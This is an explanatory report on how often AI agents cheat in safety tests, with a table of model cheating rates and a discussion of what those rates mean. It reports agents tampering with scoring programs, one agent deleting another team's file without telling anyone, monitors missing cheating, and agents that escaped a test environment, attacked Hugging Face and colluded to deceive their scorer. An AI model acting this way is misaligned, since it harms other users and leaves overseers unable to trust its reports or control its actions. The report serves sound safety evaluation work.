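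Christiano made the distinction to divide up a research problem. Training a system on a good measure of what people want might be enough when stakes are low, but avoiding catastrophes requires additional methods. He thinks low-stakes settings are still unsafe if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, because thousands of individually minor changes could add up to a very bad outcome.

### How often current agents cheat

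Besides making mistakes, an AI system can fail by breaking the rules to complete a task. The security firm Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents do this. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
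|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest and highest cheating rates among the 20 models differ by a factor of almost 80. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as including tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

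Even the lowest of these rates is far above what safety standards allow for critical functions. At 0.8%, an agent cheats about once in 125 runs. A SIL 4 system that acts only in emergencies may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The comparison is loose because most cheating is not dangerous, and because test scenarios may offer more chances to cheat than everyday work does. If the rates were the same in everyday work, a company that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day would see about eight cases a day with GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 600 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight cases a day might be acceptable if people reviewed the results and kept backups, but not if the agents ran a power grid.

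The sample is also small. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, but an agent that cheats once in a scenario may well do so again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. Faisal gives the uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, as 1.2% to 7.8%. If an agent always behaved the same way within a scenario, 25 scenarios would amount to 25 trials, and an agent with a perfect record could still cheat at a rate of up to 11%.

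Measured rates can also be too low. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also warns that even if the cheating rate stays constant, more capable models could do more harm, because they may find methods that are harder to detect and have worse effects.

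Cheating on a test has already affected outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Testing each agent alone could not have measured the risk of their acting together.
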